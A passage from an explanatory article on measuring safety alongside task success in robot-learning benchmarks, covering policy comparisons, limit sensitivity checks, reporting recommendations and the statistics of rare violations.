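Fifteen of the 18 tabletop policies succeeded in more than 90% of episodes, but 18% to 28% of their episodes were unsafe. GR00T-N1.7 succeeded far more often than OpenVLA-7B but was safe less often. In the kitchen, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded almost twice as often as GigaWorld-Policy-0.1, with about the same share of safe episodes.

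Safety and success were partly related. Robots broke a limit in 58% of failed episodes and 22% of successful ones, so clumsiness made them less safe here, unlike in Safety Gym. But when two policies did the same set of tasks, the more successful one was also safer in only about two thirds of cases. Pooling the sets of tasks made the relation look stronger, because the kitchen tasks were harder and lowered both scores. Anyone who fills in a multitrait-multimethod matrix should therefore calculate the correlations within each task.

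A training experiment adds causal evidence that the safety score can change almost independently of success. The researchers trained one policy on 607 pairs of successful episodes, with one safe and one unsafe episode in each pair. Over three training runs, its share of safe episodes rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8%, while its success rate fell only from 99.5% to 98.7%. Since the policy learned from the benchmark's own safety labels, the experiment doesn't show that the labels track real danger.

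The limits are also debatable. In one kitchen task, every successful episode by every policy broke a limit, so either the task or the limit may need changing. The researchers tested how much their choice of limits mattered by scaling them to between 0.5 and 2.5 times their original values. The top policy stayed the same in 72 of 90 comparisons. Designers of navigation benchmarks could run the same check by changing the hazards' radius.

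### What to report, and what it costs

*Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025), a survey, recommends reporting at least task success, violations, their severity, efficiency and the variation across training runs. For benchmarks with a cost signal, a short list could be:

- which events add to the cost, and which dangers it leaves out;
- return, average cost, safety probability and worst-decile cost, side by side;
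- a separate count for each kind of danger, with severity weights if there is a good source for them;
- the same scores for a motionless robot, a random one, and one trained without regard to cost;
- results for each training run, with confidence intervals;
- the correlation between cost and return across the methods compared.

Most of these improvements need only data that the simulator already produces. Extra test episodes take the most additional computation, because rare violations are hard to rule out. A policy with no violations in 100 episodes could still have them in about 3% of episodes, since a policy with that rate would complete 100 episodes without a violation about one time in twenty. By the same standard, showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes without a violation. At 1,000 steps each, that is 3 million steps, almost a third of the 10 million that Ray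 and colleagues used to train the Point robot.

Properly calculated error bars will also be wider than many readers are used to. VLA-Adapter's safety rate of 82.0% comes from 800 episodes, which gives a 95% interval of about 79% to 85%. Seven of the other policies with success rates above 90% have safety rates inside that interval, so it is premature to call VLA-Adapter the safest. Testing all policies from the same starting positions helps, because researchers can then compare them episode by episode.

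Ranking also becomes harder, because one method may have the lowest average cost, another the fewest episodes with a violation, and a third the mildest worst episodes. To publish a leaderboard with a single order, researchers would first have to choose a use for the robot and then rank the methods for that use.
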